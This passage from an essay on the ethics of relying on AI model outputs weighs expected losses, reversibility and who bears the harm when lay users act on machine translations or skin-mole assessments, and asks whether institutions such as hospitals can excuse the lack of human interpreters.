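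The rule assumes that the person consulted will catch the error. If a pharmacist catches 80% of these errors, consulting her saves $400 on average instead of $500, still far more than asking her costs. The rule also treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount. Many people would pay more than $500 to avoid a 5% chance of poisoning, just as they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

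### Judging the stakes without the numbers

A lay user rarely knows *p*. Suppose she has checked 20 translations and found no errors. If the true error rate were 14%, she would still find none about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate above 0.6% with the same confidence, she would need about 500 correct translations in a row, all of the kind she wants to rely on.

She may not know *L* either. A mistranslated menu means a disappointing meal for most diners, but it could kill someone with a nut allergy. The traveller may have no idea what a double dose of his tablets would do, and estimating that loss can take the same medical knowledge as checking the answer.

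However, she only needs to know whether the expected loss is above or below the cost of asking. She can often judge this roughly without expertise by considering whether she could undo the act, who would be harmed by a mistake, and whether the mistake would become apparent in time to correct it.

| Act | Can the user undo it? | Who would suffer? | Would a mistake show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
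| **Ordering from a translated menu** | Usually, by ordering something else | The diner | Yes, unless an allergy is involved |
| **Sending the Spanish notice** | Partly, by sending a correction | The neighbour | Probably not |
| **Following a translated dosage** | Not after swallowing the tablets | The traveller | Perhaps only after several doses |
| **Ignoring a mole that the model calls harmless** | Only if he sees a doctor early enough | The man | Perhaps not |
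| **Seeing a doctor about a mole that the model calls dangerous** | He can't recover the time and the fee | The man | Yes, at the appointment |

The man can therefore act more quickly on a warning than on reassurance, although he can't check either. The woman has to consider what her neighbour could lose as well as what she could, and she may owe him more caution than she would take for herself. These judgements can still go wrong, since a man who doesn't know that melanoma spreads may think he can safely wait.

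### When there is nobody to ask

People often defend relying on a model by saying that the alternative is nothing. Stated in full, the argument is:

1. The user has to decide before she can reach anyone who could check the answer.
2. No other source of help, such as a drawing or an official leaflet, would serve her better.
3. Acting on the model's answer is likely to turn out better than acting without it.
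4. It is reasonable to choose the best option available.
5. So it is reasonable to rely on the model.

People may accept the first two premises too quickly. For example, the traveller in Lisbon may have time to call a bilingual friend, and the pharmacist can draw the tablets beside a clock to show when to take them.

Hardwig says that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a lay person's, but his experts have studied the question. His argument therefore doesn't support the third premise when the adviser is a model with no tested record in the user's language. A model can be worse than the user's own judgement, as the 61% break-even figure for skin photographs showed. It can also prompt her to act when she would otherwise have waited.

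Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a translation the traveller would wait until morning to take his tablets, and that the delay would cause discomfort equivalent to losing $100. Relying on the translation has an expected loss of $500, so he should wait, even though the translation is 95% likely to be right. If he has a serious infection and the delay would cause harm equivalent to losing $2,000, he should rely on the translation.

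The fourth premise holds for someone who has to choose from the options in front of her, but not for an organisation that could have provided better ones. Suppose a patient who speaks only Burmese is leaving a hospital at night, and the nurse has only a translation app. The patient's reliance is compelled. If going without instructions would be riskier, she can reasonably follow the translation, and the nurse can reasonably use the app.

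Whether the hospital acted reasonably depends on why there was no interpreter. If a storm has cut the telephone lines, the argument justifies using the app. If the hospital treats Burmese patients every week and has never arranged a telephone interpreter, the argument is only an excuse, because the hospital caused the lack of an interpreter.

The hospital also has a financial reason to make this excuse. In the dosage example, an interpreter would cost the hospital $60 and save the patient an expected $500. A hospital that counts only its own costs won't pay for one. Liability and rules on human review can make the hospital take her loss into account. Even on the night of the storm, the staff can tell her that nobody has checked the translation and arrange for an interpreter to call as soon as the lines are working.
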